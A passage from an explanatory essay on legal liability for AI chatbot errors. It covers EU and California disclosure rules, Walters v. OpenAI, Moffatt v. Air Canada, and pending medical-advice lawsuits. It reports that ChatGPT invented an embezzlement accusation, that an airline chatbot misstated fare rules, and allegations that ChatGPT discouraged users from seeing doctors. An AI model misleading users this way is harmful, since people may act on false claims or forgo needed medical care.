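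The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Those are defensible priorities for a new regulator, but they suggest that it will not pursue error rates for particular groups of users first.

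### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, lists the main ones in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size and purpose, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

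CAIDP's list does not include error rates. The group argues that outsiders need to know about training data to judge a system, because the data affect its bias and reliability. This is true for researchers, who can use a summary to decide what to test, but less true for users. Even from a complete list of sources, users could not have learned that Whisper does worse on Hebrew than on Vietnamese, despite training on about the same number of hours of audio in each.

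OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures under the law. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued instead. In its December 2025 complaint, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and is too vague.

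In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of these arguments. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he ruled only that xAI had not met the high standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in May it told the appeals court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, CAIDP expected a ruling on the appeal later in the year.

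The trade-secret argument has some force against a demand for the exact mix of training data. It seems weaker against a demand for a high-level summary, which two of xAI's competitors have published. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports that aim but finds that current policies often fall short of it, partly because lawmakers have made little use of research on which disclosures work. A law requiring companies to disclose error rates by language would do more to help users decide when to trust an answer.

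### *Walters v. OpenAI*

These laws don't settle what happens when a chatbot's answer harms someone. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled on a defamation claim that Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, had brought against OpenAI.

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. When he gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links and that the case was too recent for its training data. When he kept trying, it produced a summary in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

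The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about the link and the date, OpenAI's general notices warned of errors, and he did not in fact believe the accusation.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not identify a standard of care that it had failed to meet. The court rejected the idea that offering a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.
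3. Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

The warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds, but it would probably have won without them, because the third ground did not depend on them. The most relevant warnings were also much more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes", since they concerned the document Riehl was asking about. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a general warning under the chat box would protect a company by itself.

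### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. In February 2024 it found the airline liable for negligent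 misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Walters | Moffatt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Defamation | Negligent misrepresentation |
| Who sued | The subject of the answer | The person who asked |
| Did the user believe the answer? | No | Yes, and he bought tickets |
| Product | General-purpose chatbot | An airline's customer service |
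| Subject | A third party's lawsuit | The airline's own fares |
| Loss | None that he could recover | The missed discount |

A defamation claim depends partly on how a reader would understand the words, so anything that makes the reader doubt them helps the defendant. Moffatt's claim depended on whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. A warning could also affect that, but Air Canada's defence did not depend on one, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much a warning would count.

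A warning to verify the chatbot's answers would probably have counted for less in Air Canada's case than it did in Georgia. Air Canada sets its own fares and could have checked everything its chatbot told customers about them, whereas OpenAI cannot check every possible statement about every lawsuit. And a customer told to verify an airline chatbot's answer would naturally ask the airline, which they are already doing by using its chatbot.

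Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere. If Riehl had believed the accusation and Walters had lost work because of it, OpenAI would have had a much harder time defending itself, even with the same warnings.

### Pending claims over medical advice

Two lawsuits could test the effect of warnings in cases of more serious harm. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, and that it practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

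David Rosenthal, from Washington State, makes similar allegations. He says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, and that he was later hospitalized with mental health problems. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported the suit in October. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, not court findings.

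If the accounts are accurate, OpenAI will find it harder to rely on its warnings than in the Georgia case. ChatGPT's replies in that case gave Riehl reasons to doubt the summary, whereas these plaintiffs allege that its replies steered them away from doctors, which would contradict any general advice to check important information. OpenAI could cite Reis and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and three other models recommended a professional in nearly all answers about symptoms. That would be evidence of general care, but it wouldn't show what ChatGPT told Winters.

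Experiments on warnings could also matter. The Georgia court considered how a reasonable reader would understand ChatGPT's output, while Kıyak and colleagues measured what medical students did and found that a warning barely changed how far they followed its advice. A plaintiff could argue that a company that knows this has not taken reasonable care by displaying a warning. The company could reply that the law does not usually require a warning to work on everyone.

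### Notices and deceptive claims

A regulator can also check whether a company's statements to its users are true. The US Federal Trade Commission used its power over deceptive practices to challenge IntelliVision's claim of zero bias.

A warning gives limited protection against this kind of case. Under the FTC's long-standing approach, a disclaimer can clarify an advertising claim but cannot correct a false one. A company that advertised a chatbot as equally accurate in every language, without evidence, could not defend the claim by pointing to a warning at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot "can make mistakes".

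### Who should bear the risk of a wrong answer

Critics object that notices shift the burden of errors from the company to its users. Pataranutaporn made this argument about medical answers, and Bhardwaj wants US courts to hold the companies accountable for harm (*AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, 2026). The objection is strongest for errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a language it handles badly, and each gets 100 answers a year. Checking every answer for two minutes would take them about 3.3 million hours a year in total. The company could find the pattern by testing each model once with a few thousand questions, and then fix it or warn those users.

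Notices also don't reach everyone an AI output affects. Walters had not agreed to ChatGPT's terms. A patient whose doctor uses a transcription tool has usually not read the model card, and someone whose photograph is in a police database has no say in how officers read a match. A warning may influence what the user does, but it is hard to see why it should reduce what a company owes to people other than the user.

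The argument for notices is that general-purpose products need them. A chatbot that answers open questions will sometimes be wrong, unless it declines so often that few people would use it. Its developer also can't tell, as the user can, whether a date is for a pub quiz or a court filing. If developers were liable for every false answer, however careful they had been, the safest product would answer only a short list of approved questions. The Georgia court had a similar concern when it refused to treat operating ChatGPT as negligent in itself.

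This is a convincing case for having a notice, but not for letting any notice excuse any error. A general warning seems a fair excuse for a mistake that the company could not have predicted and the user could easily have checked. It is a poor excuse when the company knew, or could have found out with little effort, that its product often failed for a particular group.

However, the law may discourage specific notices, which are more useful. A company that publishes a 38% error rate for Icelandic gives a future plaintiff proof that it knew of the problem, while a notice that its model "can make mistakes" proves very little. Courts could reduce this risk by giving specific warnings more weight than general ones, and the reasoning in *Walters* offers some support for that. Lawmakers could reduce it further by requiring every large provider to publish the same figures, since a company could then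 no longer protect itself by not measuring its error rates.
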